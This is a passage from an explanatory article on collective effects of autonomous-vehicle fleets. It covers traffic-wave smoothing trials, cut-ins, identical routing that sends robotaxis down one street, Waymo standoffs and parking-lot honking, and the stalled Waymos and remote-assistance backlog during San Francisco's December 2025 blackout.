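The waves did not go away, and Lee and colleagues had not expected them to. They report that on the 16th, two cars with active controllers damped a wave. It grew again as four cars with inactive controllers drove through it, and several active cars further along then damped it once more. They also report high fuel use around 8:25 that morning on one stretch where every controller was off, and nothing similar the next day.

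These episodes fit the theory but are weak evidence for it. Waves grow and shrink on their own, traffic differs from one day to the next, and Lee and colleagues chose the examples after seeing the data. The stretch with high fuel use is also partly on a hill, where cars burn more fuel anyway.

The most precise result concerns one Toyota in the trial. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, gave it software that calculates three limits on acceleration and applies the lowest. One keeps the car safe even if the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can, one brings the speed towards a target, and one is based on a prediction of what the vehicle ahead will do. Over the 1.4 kilometres behind the Toyota, the variance of speeds was 50% lower than in front of it. The effect was strongest in the first few hundred metres, and the oscillations reappeared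 about 600 metres behind the car.

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the 50% cut in variance on the freeway reduced the standard deviation of speeds by about 29%, compared with 81% in the best period on the circular track. The freeway result also comes from only one car on one morning.

The 600-metre range also helps explain why the waves survived. If congested traffic has 40 cars per kilometre in each lane, one controlled car calms about 24 others at most. To cover the whole road, roughly one car in 25 would need to be controlled, with its controller always switched on. The trial had a smaller share than that even on its better day.

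CIRCLES aimed to make freeway traffic at least 10% more energy-efficient, according to *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025). Lee and colleagues give no overall saving for the trial, and their fuel figures come from models that calculate consumption from each vehicle's movements. Researchers are still estimating how much smoothing the waves could save. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) does so using more than 500,000 vehicle paths from nine weeks of weekday mornings on the same road in 2024.

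Smoother traffic would be welcome on a freeway, but on a city street evenly spaced cars leave pedestrians fewer chances to cross.

### Drivers who cut in

A car can damp a wave by following at a longer distance or by letting a gap open, but both leave room that another driver can take. A driver who moves into a short gap forces the car behind to brake, which can start a new wave.

*The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow* (Song, 2026) models what happens if human drivers learn that AVs always give way. A driver who wants to change lanes predicts how the car in the next lane will respond. Drivers expect an AV to brake, so they cut into some gaps in front of it that they would consider too risky in front of a human driver.

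In Song's model, these cut-ins trigger phantom jams and reduce the number of vehicles the road can carry. The loss is greatest when about 45% of the vehicles are AVs, because there are then many human drivers to cut in and many AVs for them to exploit. As a city's AV fleet grew, traffic could get worse for years before it improved.

The result depends on the assumption that drivers know exactly what an AV will do and take full advantage of it. Real lane changes look milder so far. In *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025) analysed 7,636 lane changes recorded by Waymo's cars. They sorted the vehicles by driving style into a cooperative group and a more aggressive one. AVs fell into the cooperative group more often than human drivers did, both when changing lanes and when another vehicle moved in ahead.

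Chung and colleagues also looked for social dilemmas, in which each driver is tempted to be aggressive although both would do better by cooperating. These arose for about 4% of the vehicles changing lanes and 11% of those behind them, so in most lane changes drivers had little to gain from aggression. But Chung and colleagues present the work mainly as a method, because the dataset contains inaccuracies. Waymo first released the dataset in 2021, when its cars were still rare and few drivers had had a chance to learn how they behaved.

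Human drivers may also follow AVs differently. Chung and colleagues cite a study of real traffic in which people kept a shorter but steadier distance behind an AV than behind a human-driven car. The shorter distance would make the line of cars less stable, but the steadiness should help, so the net effect is unclear.

### Cars that look after themselves

The Nashville cars were meant to help everyone, but a robotaxi company mainly wants its own passengers to arrive soon. This need not harm other drivers. In *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits*, Chen, Li and Zhang (2025) used trial and error to train simulated AVs to choose lanes, rewarding each only for its own speed. The AVs and the human drivers tended to separate into groups, and both then travelled faster than when they were fully mixed.

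This works because Chen and colleagues assume that AVs need less distance from one another than human drivers do. AVs that travel together then take up less road, which benefits everybody. In the cruise control tests, however, disturbances grew faster at the shortest following setting than at the longest for nearly all the cars, so a tightly packed group could save space and still amplify every slowdown. Only cars that respond faster than those in the tests could safely save space this way without amplifying slowdowns.

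Coordinated AVs can also fail to help until there are enough of them. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (Wang, He and Li, 2026) models a stretch of freeway where vehicles joining and leaving have to cross paths. Some through traffic can avoid the conflict by moving over a lane. When AVs choose their lanes to reduce total delay, human drivers adjust to suit themselves and can cancel the benefit. As the share of AVs rises, delay stays the same for a while, drops at a threshold, and then levels off again. A pilot with a few cars could therefore show no effect even if a larger fleet would reduce delay.

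### When a test of one car is enough

A test with two cars is enough to measure g, the follower's change in speed divided by that of the car ahead. The test must cover different following settings and speeds, and include slow changes as well as sudden ones, because the sedan that reduced speed swings repeating every 6 seconds amplified those repeating every 35 seconds. A test that checks only whether the car stops in time will miss the problem, since all seven models could keep a safe distance from the car ahead and still be string unstable.

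The result for one car predicts how the whole line will behave if every car responds in the same way, reacts only to the car directly ahead, and stays within the range tested. A fleet with identical software comes closer to meeting these conditions than human traffic does, so its collective effect is easier to predict.

Even then, the prediction can be too optimistic. When Gunter and colleagues used their two-car data to simulate the line of eight, the last car slowed only to about 33 mph, but on the road it dropped below 25 mph. Small errors in g add up along the line, and a car may respond differently to a large slowdown than to a small one. One of the seven models, a hybrid, braked well but accelerated slowly, and a single set of numbers could not describe both behaviors properly.

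A line of eight cars was long enough to reveal a g of 1.23, but a g of 1.02 is harder to detect. One car would turn a 6 mph dip into a 6.12 mph dip, a difference that ordinary variation between test runs could easily hide. After 100 cars, though, the dip would be about seven times its original size. Detecting a g this small would take many repeated runs or a much longer line.

Cut-ins need a different kind of test, because they depend on what other drivers have learned about the car. Neither two cars on a closed track nor a line of a hundred identical cars can reproduce that. But robotaxis already record their own speed and track the vehicles around them, so an operator could calculate g from ordinary trips, count how often drivers cut in, and check whether either number rises as the fleet grows.

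## Robotaxis that choose the same street or block each other

A line of cars amplifies a slowdown because each car reacts to the one ahead. A fleet can also crowd a street without its cars reacting to one another, because the same software sends them all the same way. This seems to have happened on a dead-end street in Atlanta in the spring of 2026.

### Empty cars in a cul-de-sac

In May 2026, people living on Battleview Drive, a residential street in the northwest of the city, told the local station WSB-TV that empty Waymos kept driving in, turning round at the end and leaving. They had first noticed the cars about two months earlier, and large groups had been coming for a couple of weeks, usually early in the morning. One neighbour thought 50 had come through between 6 and 7 the previous day.

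That estimate is the only figure for the traffic at its worst, and it may count some cars more than once. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Why a fleet of self-driving Waymo SUVs flooded a quiet Atlanta street* describes residents' videos of more than a dozen cars taking the same path in and out. WSB-TV's reporter visited mid-morning and saw only one Waymo, with somebody in the driver's seat. But another neighbour said almost every small cul-de-sac in the area had the same problem.

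Good Morning America's *Empty Waymo vehicles swarm Atlanta cul-de-sac* (2026) describes a Step2Kid sign, a neon figure with a flag, that one resident put in the road. The sign kept the Waymos out of the cul-de-sac, but more kept arriving, and at one point eight were stuck trying to turn round. BGR's *Driverless Waymo Taxis Are Bugging Out In Atlanta*, which draws on a CBS report, puts the number at a dozen or more. Any one of these cars would have satisfied a tester, since it stopped for an obstacle and looked for another way. But if a turn takes a minute and only one car can turn at a time, eight cars that arrive together need eight minutes, and the waiting cars block the way out.

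Waymo said it had "already worked with our fleet partner to address this routing behavior". It did not say what had caused the behaviour or how many cars were involved. It told FOX 5 Atlanta that it stages cars, meaning that it keeps empty ones in busy areas so that they can reach passengers quickly. Staging could explain why the cars were in the neighbourhood, but not why they drove into a dead end and straight out again. Perhaps the software rated the cul-de-sac as an easy place to turn round and chose it for every idle car in the area.

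The extra traffic hardly affected how long it took to cross the road. By the formula for random traffic, a person who needs 7 seconds to cross would wait less than a second on average if fifty cars an hour each passed twice. Residents complained that they were afraid. People on a dead-end street expect few cars, so they let children and pets out, and one neighbour said that it no longer felt safe with children getting on the bus in the morning. According to BGR, a resident also said that neighbours had "almost lost pets" and that the cars were speeding, though speed is hard to judge from a phone video.

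CBS News' *Self-driving cars keep turning down a dead-end San Francisco street* describes a similar case from 2021, in which up to 50 Waymos a day, with safety drivers aboard, turned round at the end of 15th Avenue. The cause is clearer here. The city had restricted traffic on Lake Street, which crosses 15th Avenue just before the dead end, and Waymo said its cars were obeying the restriction, according to Silicon UK. A car heading north could not turn onto Lake Street, so it continued to the dead end and came back.

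Waymo said its software was obeying "the same road rules that any car is required to follow". That was true of each car, but a human driver who had made this mistake once would probably not have repeated it the next day. A restriction meant to make one street quieter sent one car after another past the neighbours instead.

### How one fleet ends up on one street

Routing software gives every stretch of road on its map a score, which is mostly travel time but can include penalties for things like difficult turns. It then picks the route with the lowest total. Two cars with the same software, map and traffic data will get the same route between the same two places, even if it is only a second faster than the alternative.

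Human drivers are less uniform. Transport researchers often model their choices with a logit formula, in which the share of drivers who take route A is

1 / (1 + e^(−θΔ))

Δ is the number of seconds by which A looks faster, and θ measures how consistently drivers act on that difference. If θ is 0.05 and A looks 5 seconds faster, 56% of drivers take it. Software that always picks the route that looks faster corresponds to an infinitely large θ, so all of the cars take A.

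Suppose 100 robotaxis have to cross a district at about the same time and can use either of two streets. Each street takes 10 minutes, plus 6 seconds for every robotaxi on it. The latest traffic report makes street A look 5 seconds faster.

| How the cars divide | Trip on A | Trip on B | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| All take A, as identical software would | 20 minutes | – | 20 minutes |
| 56 take A and 44 take B, as people might | 15.6 minutes | 14.4 minutes | 15.1 minutes |
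| 50 take each | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |

In the first row, every car makes the best choice that its information allows, and every trip takes 5 minutes longer than necessary. The next report will show A as slow and B as empty, so the next hundred cars will all take B and also need 20 minutes. Human drivers who follow the same navigation app can bunch up like this too, but some drivers don't use the app and others ignore its advice.

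A fleet operator can prevent bunching more easily than separate drivers can, because it knows where all its cars are going. In this example, it could add 6 seconds to a street's estimated travel time for each robotaxi already assigned to it, which would divide the cars evenly. It could also limit how many empty cars may enter a residential street in an hour, which would have ended the procession on Battleview Drive whatever its cause. But the operator would have to look at the whole fleet's routes to discover that it needed such a limit, because each car's record would show only a short visit without a collision.

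### A bad arrangement that no driver can leave

Better information would prevent the bunching in that example, but some bad route choices persist even when everyone is perfectly informed. Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, simulated 22 drivers who make the same trip every day and choose between two routes. Route 0 is shorter, but cars on it have to give way to cars on route 1.

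If all 22 drivers take route 0, the average trip lasts 53.1 seconds. If they all take route 1, it lasts 65.9 seconds, 24% longer. But a driver who leaves route 1 on her own gains nothing, because she then has to wait for the others to go past. Both arrangements are equilibria, so drivers who each make their best choice can all stay on the slower route.

Psarou and colleagues let simulated people use the network for 200 days, until they had settled into one of the two arrangements. They then replaced 10 of the 22 people with AVs that chose their routes by reinforcement learning. Each AV tried the routes day after day and increasingly chose whichever had been faster. Each AV received its departure time and the number of earlier cars that had taken each route. Otherwise, it drove like the person it had replaced.

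A single AV found the best route with every algorithm tested. When ten AVs learned together, only two of the seven algorithms, IPPO and MAPPO, settled on the right routes, and when they started from the faster arrangement, this took thousands of simulated days. With the other five, the AVs were still choosing almost at random after 8,000 days, or about 22 years of daily trips. Some algorithms began to fail with only three to five AVs. Learning together is harder because the other AVs are part of the traffic, so a route that was quick yesterday may be slow today because several of them have just tried it too.

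When the simulation started from the faster arrangement, the five unsuccessful algorithms raised the average trip for all 22 vehicles from 53 seconds to between 67 and 72. The remaining human drivers each lost 33 to 36 hours over the whole simulation, or about 15 seconds a trip. Even with IPPO and MAPPO, they each lost 12 to 13 hours, mostly while the AVs were learning. When the simulation started from the slower arrangement, human drivers saved a little time because they stayed on the road with priority while some of the AVs tried the other road.

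In another version, the simulated people could also change their routes in response to the AVs. Even IPPO and MAPPO then failed to keep the faster arrangement, and the average trip rose to 70 seconds or more.

This is a toy network, and nothing suggests that Waymo lets its cars learn their routes separately by trial and error on public streets. A company using this method could train the cars in a simulator first, but Psarou and colleagues argue that existing simulators don't represent people's route choices well enough, so some of the learning would have to happen in real traffic. That is a good reason for caution, but a company could also avoid the problem by planning routes for the whole fleet.

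### Milder effects on real street maps

In simulations of real cities, the AVs do learn useful routes. *RouteRL* (2025) presents software for such simulations. In a test on part of Cologne's street network, 40 of 100 drivers switched to AVs. The AVs arrived earlier than the human drivers under every type of behaviour tested, but they could make people's trips longer.

*Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1,035 vehicles in the German city of Ingolstadt, each with four possible routes. People chose their routes for 300 days, then 40% of them switched to self-driving cars. These cars trained for 10,000 days and were then scored over another 100 days.

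In one version, each AV tried only to shorten its own trip. In another, it also counted part of the delay it caused to others, so that it tried to maximise

−(own travel time) − β × (total delay to other vehicles)

The researchers measured the delay a car caused by running the same day again without that car, keeping everybody else's route the same, and adding up how much sooner the others arrived. The weight β determines how much this delay counts.

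| What the AVs take into account | Human drivers' trips | AV trips | All trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only their own time | 1.7% longer | 3.7% shorter | 0.5% shorter |
| Also a tenth of the delay they cause (β = 0.1) | 1.1% longer | 3.8% shorter | 0.9% shorter |

A 1.7% loss is about 10 seconds on a ten-minute trip. Counting the delay to others reduced that loss by more than the results varied between runs, without reducing the AVs' gain. But doubling β to 0.2 helped human drivers by only another 0.1 percentage points and cut the AVs' gain by 1.3 points.

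These effects are small and occur with a far larger share of AVs than any city has today. People in the simulation could not change their routes once the AVs had arrived, so it cannot show whether doing so would have recovered some of the lost time.

Reducing delay for other traffic can lengthen the trips of a few cars. When only the tenth of AVs with the most influence on traffic took into account the delay they caused, their trips became 0.2% longer than before the switch, while those of the other AVs became 4.2% shorter. A private owner would have little reason to accept that setting, but a robotaxi company could accept it more easily because the average AV trip was no slower than when every AV minimized only its own travel time.

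The formula counts only delay to vehicles, so if two streets carry the same traffic, it treats the one past a school the same as the one past a warehouse.

### Waymos that blocked one another

Cars on the same street also have to get past each other. On 6 December 2025, three Waymos blocked a sloping dead-end street in San Francisco's North Beach. KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds* reports that a man who had come out of his garage complained that he was just trying to leave and called it a "Waymo standoff". A video of the scene drew millions of views.

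The standoff between three Waymo cars in San Francisco began when two of them, both empty, touched at low speed during a multi-point turn, according to a Waymo statement in Zhou (2025), *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*. ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* reports that the third car was coming from the other direction and appeared to have stopped when it sensed them. Conrad, writing for the local website Broke-Ass Stuart, says a worker got the car stuck in its turn to back out, which freed the other two. Waymo says its staff then drove the two damaged or stranded cars back to the depot.

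Other cases look more like true standoffs. Zhou describes a video from November 2024 in which two Waymos were stuck behind a delivery van in San Francisco. A third had stopped while trying to pass the van from the opposite direction, and a fourth was stuck behind it. Miami New Times' *Waymo standoff blocks Miami Beach intersection* describes a 21-second video in which two Waymos sit motionless at a junction while traffic builds behind one of them, until one turns right and bystanders cheer. DM News' *Two Waymo Robotaxis Get Stuck Head-to-Head on San Francisco Side Street* describes another pair that met on a street wide enough for only one car and repeatedly tried to edge past each other.

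Waymos can also block a street because they all react to an obstacle in the same way. In April 2024, six of them held up traffic at a freeway on-ramp in San Francisco until human drivers got out and moved traffic cones. In December 2025, several stopped traffic in both directions in the South of Market district when one had trouble entering a garage. A man there told KTVU that people could be stuck for 10 to 15 minutes.

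Viral videos are a poor guide to how often robotaxis block each other. Robotaxis in San Francisco must pass each other many times a day without trouble, and people don't film those encounters. But a standoff that clears after 20 seconds is unlikely to appear in any official record, so there could be many more standoffs than the handful of known cases.

### Cars that honked at each other

The clearest case of Waymos triggering each other's behavior was their honking at one another in a parking lot. The company began keeping off-duty cars in a lot in South of Market at the end of July 2024, according to IoT World Today's *Waymo Self-Driving Taxis Get Software Update, Silences Honking*. It had recently programmed its cars to honk if another car got too close while reversing towards them. ABC7 News' *Waymo shares new details on honking robotaxis in SF* (2024) compares this to a person honking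 at someone who backs out of a parking space without looking.

This worked well on the street, but in the lot the reversing car was usually another Waymo. InsideEVs reports that several cars lined up there at once, caused a traffic jam and honked at each other. heise online's *Honking in parking lots at night* describes chain reactions that kept the neighbours awake.

Waymo told the Los Angeles Times that its cars "may briefly honk" in its lots (*Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking*, 2024). A neighbour objected to the word "briefly" because the honking happened several times a day. Waymo changed the software and admitted that it had not quite anticipated the problem in its own parking lots.

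A test in which a person reversed a car towards a Waymo would have confirmed that the feature worked. Finding the fault would have required several Waymos parking together, which a company that parks hundreds of cars every night could easily arrange. Unlike many effects of a fleet, this one did not depend on how the public adapts over months or years.

### Why identical rules get stuck

When two self-driving cars meet in a street with room for only one, one must wait while the other goes. If both follow the rule "wait until the other car has clearly decided what to do", neither detects a decision, so both keep waiting. If both instead follow the rule "go if the other car is waiting", both start, detect each other moving and stop again.

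In practice, two cars never face exactly the same situation. One is slightly closer, or its sensors detect the other a moment earlier, and this is usually enough to settle who goes first. But a car programmed to be cautious may ignore small differences because it requires more certainty before moving, which makes a standoff more likely.

Human drivers get out of such situations by waving or flashing their headlights. Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San Jose State University, told Zhou that AVs lack these cues and rely on rigid rules, so they can hesitate when several of them meet. Engineers can give AVs substitutes for these cues.

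The simplest is a random delay. Suppose each car waits for a random time of up to 5 seconds before it moves, and needs half a second to notice that the other has started. The chance that they start too close together is

1 − (1 − 0.5/5)² = 0.19

If that happens, they stop and each draws a new delay. The chance that they are still stuck after three attempts is 0.19³, or about 0.7%. The cars don't have to communicate, and both still brake if they come too close. Sequential Chicken, the crossing model that Soni and Fox tested, also uses chance to separate two players in the same position.

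A priority rule avoids even that short delay. On hills too narrow for two cars to pass, California law requires the car going down to give way and to reverse if necessary. But a rule has to cover every case, and the one for four-way stops doesn't. When two cars arrive at the same moment, the one on the right goes first. If four arrive together, each has another on its right, so all four should wait. Cars that can exchange messages could use a rule that always produces an order, such as letting the car with the lowest serial number go first.

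Hammond and colleagues point out that agents with the same goal can also coordinate by having one announce its plan and the others adjust, because none has a reason to lie. This suits cars from one company, but cars from competing companies would each have a small reason to claim the right to go first.

A central dispatcher can solve problems that a rule for two cars cannot. In the video with the delivery van, the third Waymo could not back up because the fourth was behind it. Even if both sides had agreed that the third should give way, the fourth would have had to move first. Bryant Walker Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that freeing robotaxis that block each other, as they did during San Francisco's power cut, may require moving particular cars before others, which is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent. But a dispatcher needs a working connection to every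 car and enough staff to handle all the requests.

### Cars that follow different conventions

Running different software would prevent some standoffs, since a car programmed to yield readily would quickly let a more assertively programmed one go first. But it causes problems when cars need to do the same thing. When an ambulance comes up behind two cars driving side by side, it can get past about equally well if both move right or both move left, but they may block its path if they choose different sides.

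| Situation | What has to happen | Cars with the same rules | Cars with different rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars meet in a narrow street | One goes and the other waits | May both wait | Pass easily if one is more assertive |
| An ambulance approaches from behind | Both move to the same side | Clear the way | May block it |

Hammond and colleagues tested the ambulance case with language models. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on American driving rules, under which cars move to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which cars move to the left. A third model, GPT-4 Vision, converted pictures of a simulated two-lane road into written descriptions. The two trained models then each chose an action, such as changing lanes or keeping their speed, without communicating. A run counted as a failure if their choices conflicted and blocked the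 ambulance.

Two copies of GPT-3.5 without the special training failed in 2 of 40 runs, while the American and Indian models failed in 31 of 40. That difference is far too large to be chance, but some of the failures could come from the training itself rather than from the clash between the rules, because Hammond and colleagues report no runs with two models trained on the same country's rules.

GPT-3.5 is not driving software, and it was already an old model when the report appeared in 2025. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment is simple and may not reflect real cars, which have complex sensors and control their movements continuously. A real AV could also watch which way the car beside it was moving and follow, whereas these models had to choose in advance.

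The clash of national rules is also unlikely on a real street, because a company that operates in Atlanta will program its cars for Georgia's traffic law. Conflicts are more likely where the law gives no rule, for example about which car should reverse when two meet on a narrow, level street. Two companies could each choose a sensible rule, test it thoroughly with their own cars, and discover only in traffic that the two rules conflict. A test for this would pair cars from different companies that operate in the same city and compare the results with those for pairs from the same company.

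## Many robotaxis stopping at once

When two or three Waymos block each other, they disrupt only one street. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and that evening Waymos stopped at dark junctions across the city.

### The evening of 20 December

The timing comes mostly from text messages between Mayor Daniel Lurie and Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana. The San Francisco Chronicle obtained the messages, and Mass Transit carries the Chronicle's report as *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

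| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Saturday afternoon | The substation burns and traffic lights go dark. Waymos treat the junctions as four-way stops and carry on. |
| 4 p.m. | Waymo tells the Chronicle that its cars are still serving the city. |
| 5:46 p.m. | Lurie texts Mawakana that a Waymo is keeping a fire engine from a fire on Grant Avenue. |
| 6 p.m. | Waymo pauses its service. |
| 8:24 p.m. | Mawakana writes that all the places Lurie has listed are clear, and that the cars have pulled over or are on their way to base. |
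| Sunday, 7 p.m. | Waymo announces that it will resume service. |

Lurie sent five messages in three hours, naming places from Chinatown to the Inner Sunset. At first he got a thumbs-up emoji in reply. Mawakana later told him that her teams had cleared the cars before 7 p.m. and should have let him know.

Waymo explained the slow start at a hearing of the city's Board of Supervisors on 2 March 2026. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the cars coped well early on but that requests for help built up towards evening. PG&E's estimates of when the power would return also proved too optimistic. Waymo let trips in progress finish because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations.

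Pausing the service could not clear the streets at once, because an empty car had to cross more junctions without working traffic lights to reach its depot and might need help at each one. Waymo told its cars to park where they could and brought them back in waves. Power returned to most customers by midday on Sunday, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*.

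### What the figures count

Three days after the power cut, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reported that the company's cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. In January, a Waymo representative refused to give state regulators the number of stalled cars or a timeline, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). A judge reprimanded the company for this. By the March hearing, the number of stops was public. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports 1,593 stoppages of at least two minutes each in the affected area.

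The two figures are compatible, because a car that waited five minutes at a dark signal and then crossed could count towards both. If every stop happened at a dark signal, at most 23% of the crossings involved a wait of two minutes or more. Some of those waits were not caused by Waymo, because the streets were gridlocked and human drivers were stuck too, though nobody appears to have counted how often.

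Waymo told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of its cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis in the official SFCTA summary of the hearing must therefore be the number of stops, or about two per car.

Somebody had to retrieve the car by hand in at least 63 cases, about 4% of the stops. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* says the 63 cars had stopped in junctions to wait for human instructions, and that most of the others pulled over and parked. It is less clear who moved them. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, said that city crews had to move many and had become "a default roadside assistance" for Waymo. According to SFCTA's summary, first responders moved at least two of the cars.

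Carroll told the hearing that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. According to GSMinfo, a Ukrainian site that summarises Fast Company's review of city documents, the calls took nearly three hours in total. If that total includes the 53-minute hold, the other 30 calls averaged about four minutes, which is still a long time for a dispatcher trying to get a fire engine through.

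If each lasted two minutes, the 1,593 stops would add up to 53 hours. The true total must be higher, but Waymo would not tell the supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

### Who had to wait

According to SFCTA, Waymos delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. One was the substation fire that caused the blackout, and the car in the firefighters' way had stopped because of that blackout. GSMinfo says the car delayed them by several minutes. A Waymo also drove into an area that the fire department had told it to avoid, and a firefighter had to leave other work to deal with it.

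Waymo's representative told the regulators in January that its cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". Only three cases are known, but a 40-minute delay to an ambulance is very serious. The city had been worried about this for years. In August 2023, its presentation *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (City and County of San Francisco, 2023) said that a fire can double in size in one minute, and that unexpected stops by Cruise's driverless cars had lasted from minutes to hours. Fortune (2025) reports that the heads of the city's fire and transport departments had flagged dozens of standstills before the state approved the expansion of robotaxi services. In December 2025 the city had to deal with dozens of standstills in one evening.

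GSMinfo reports that calls to 911 rose by 40%, though a blackout would raise them even without robotaxis. A video shown at the hearing showed fire engines and the city's Muni buses stuck behind Waymos. Waymo says the dark traffic signals were the main cause of the gridlock. That is probably true, since the streets jammed as soon as the signals went out and police had to direct traffic.

No official record appears to describe what happened to people on foot, who lost their walk signals when the traffic lights failed. A Waymo stopped on a crosswalk forces people to walk around it into the junction, where other drivers may not see them. People with wheelchairs or pushchairs may be unable to cross there at all.

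### From a routine check to a backlog

When a Waymo reaches a traffic light that has lost power, it sometimes sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm its choice before it goes. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the assistant indicates the safest action without taking over the driving, and the car then normally proceeds on its own. Waymo says it introduced these checks out of caution in its early days and that they worked in smaller outages.

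CBS News reports that Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at any time for its whole fleet. The Voice of San Francisco describes the 70 as the entire group, which would mean fewer are on duty at once. Seventy is plenty on an ordinary day. At five requests per 1,000 miles and an assumed average of 10 mph, 800 cars would generate about 40 requests an hour.

In a blackout, every car has a reason to request a check from an assistant at the same time. With 70 assistants and 800 cars, which are real figures, a backlog can build quickly. Assuming each check takes 30 seconds and each car requests one every five minutes, the assistants can complete 140 checks a minute while the cars request 160. The backlog then grows by 20 requests a minute and reaches 600 after half an hour.

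That pace could not last, because a car that is waiting for an answer makes no new requests. Once 100 cars have stopped, the other 700 make 140 requests a minute, which is as many as the assistants can handle. In general, if N cars are in the area, the assistants clear C requests a minute and a moving car asks every a minutes, the number of stopped cars settles at about

N − C × a

With these values, 100 cars (800 − 140 × 5) stop for about 43 seconds each. This would annoy other drivers, but it would hardly paralyse a city.

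However, stopped cars also cause further requests. A Waymo that comes up behind another Waymo in the middle of a junction has a new reason to request help, and an assistant may need longer to understand a junction full of stopped cars. The table shows what happens if requests become more frequent or take longer to handle.

| Time per check | A moving car asks every | Cars stopped | Length of each stop |
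|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 100 | 43 seconds |
| 30 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 450 | 3 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 625 | 18 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 713 | 20 minutes |

Fleet size matters in the same way. With the values in the first row, 700 cars would cause no lasting backlog. With 1,200 cars, roughly Waymo's more recent number around San Francisco, 500 would be stopped at any moment. If the company expanded the fleet by half without hiring more assistants, five times as many cars would be standing in the road.

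Slow answers may have caused more trouble on 20 December than the number of requests. If all 7,000 crossings took place within four hours and every one required a check, there would have been 29 requests a minute, about a fifth of what 70 assistants could handle at 30 seconds each. At that rate, the assistants would have fallen behind only if each check took more than 2.4 minutes. Other explanations are possible: the requests may have come in bursts, cars may have asked several times at the same junction, and some assistants were presumably busy with other cities. Waymo would not tell the supervisors how many assistants it has per car, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

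### Answering the right car first

Bryant Walker Smith, the legal scholar who pointed out that some of the stopped Waymos were blocking others, suspected that the queue of requests was part of the problem. He has seen companies in the industry with poor systems for sorting and reassigning requests when staff can't answer them all. He argues that such a system can cause much longer delays than a staff shortage alone.

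Six Waymos blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf that evening and seven blocked a road at Alamo Square, according to GSMinfo. Suppose six cars stand in a row, only the front one has room to move, and any car that gets an answer before it has room must send another request. If the assistants start at the front, they need six answers to clear the row. If they pick one of the remaining cars at random each time, they need on average six answers to move the first car, five to move the next, and so on, or 21 in total. An assistant who sees only one car's request at a time can't tell that another car has to move before the answer will work.

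Smith also raised the possibility that the assistants answered but the cars rejected everything they suggested. In its own account, Waymo mentions only the backlog and the delays it caused.

### Waymo's changes and the argument about the human link

Waymo apologised at the hearing for being so hard to reach. Chinmay Jain, a product director, said the company can now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so that cars at dark traffic lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Waymo has also given its hotline staff more training and now ranks problems by urgency. Speakers at the hearing also discussed paying workers from companies such as the delivery service DoorDash to help with stalled cars.

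Waymo could hire more assistants instead of telling the cars about the outage, but that would be expensive. At two minutes per check, answering 160 requests a minute would take 320 people, most of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day. Telling the cars about the outage removes the requests, but it also removes the chance for an assistant to stop a car from making a mistake. Waymo has not published how often that happened. If it was rare, dropping the checks does little harm.

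William Riggs, the University of San Francisco professor who had ridden in the more assertive Waymos, says the required link to humans was itself the weakness. He told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, but that regulators had insisted on one, and "we set ourselves up for failure". CBS News also says that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with their base. This doesn't fit well with Waymo's account, in which the requests arrived and piled up. Both could be true in different places, but an overloaded support centre and a failed network need different remedies.

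Riggs is right that a car should not depend on someone remote to get out of a junction. Blaming the regulators is less convincing, because requiring a car to have a connection doesn't require it to stay stopped until somebody answers. Waymo says it designed the confirmation checks itself and had not adapted them to its larger fleet.

Smith objects to what a car does while it waits. A self-driving car that cannot continue its trip should reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, and Smith has pushed for four years for a minimum standard for what counts as one. If a car just pauses in a lane open to traffic where a human driver would not, he says, it arguably belongs at Level 3. That level requires someone to be ready to take over on request, but a Waymo often has nobody aboard.

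Elon Musk posted that the power cut did not affect Tesla's robotaxis. Smart Cities Dive notes that they had human drivers aboard. With a driver in each car, no queue for assistance can form, but this arrangement also loses most of the benefit of a driverless car.

### The night Apollo Go stopped in Wuhan

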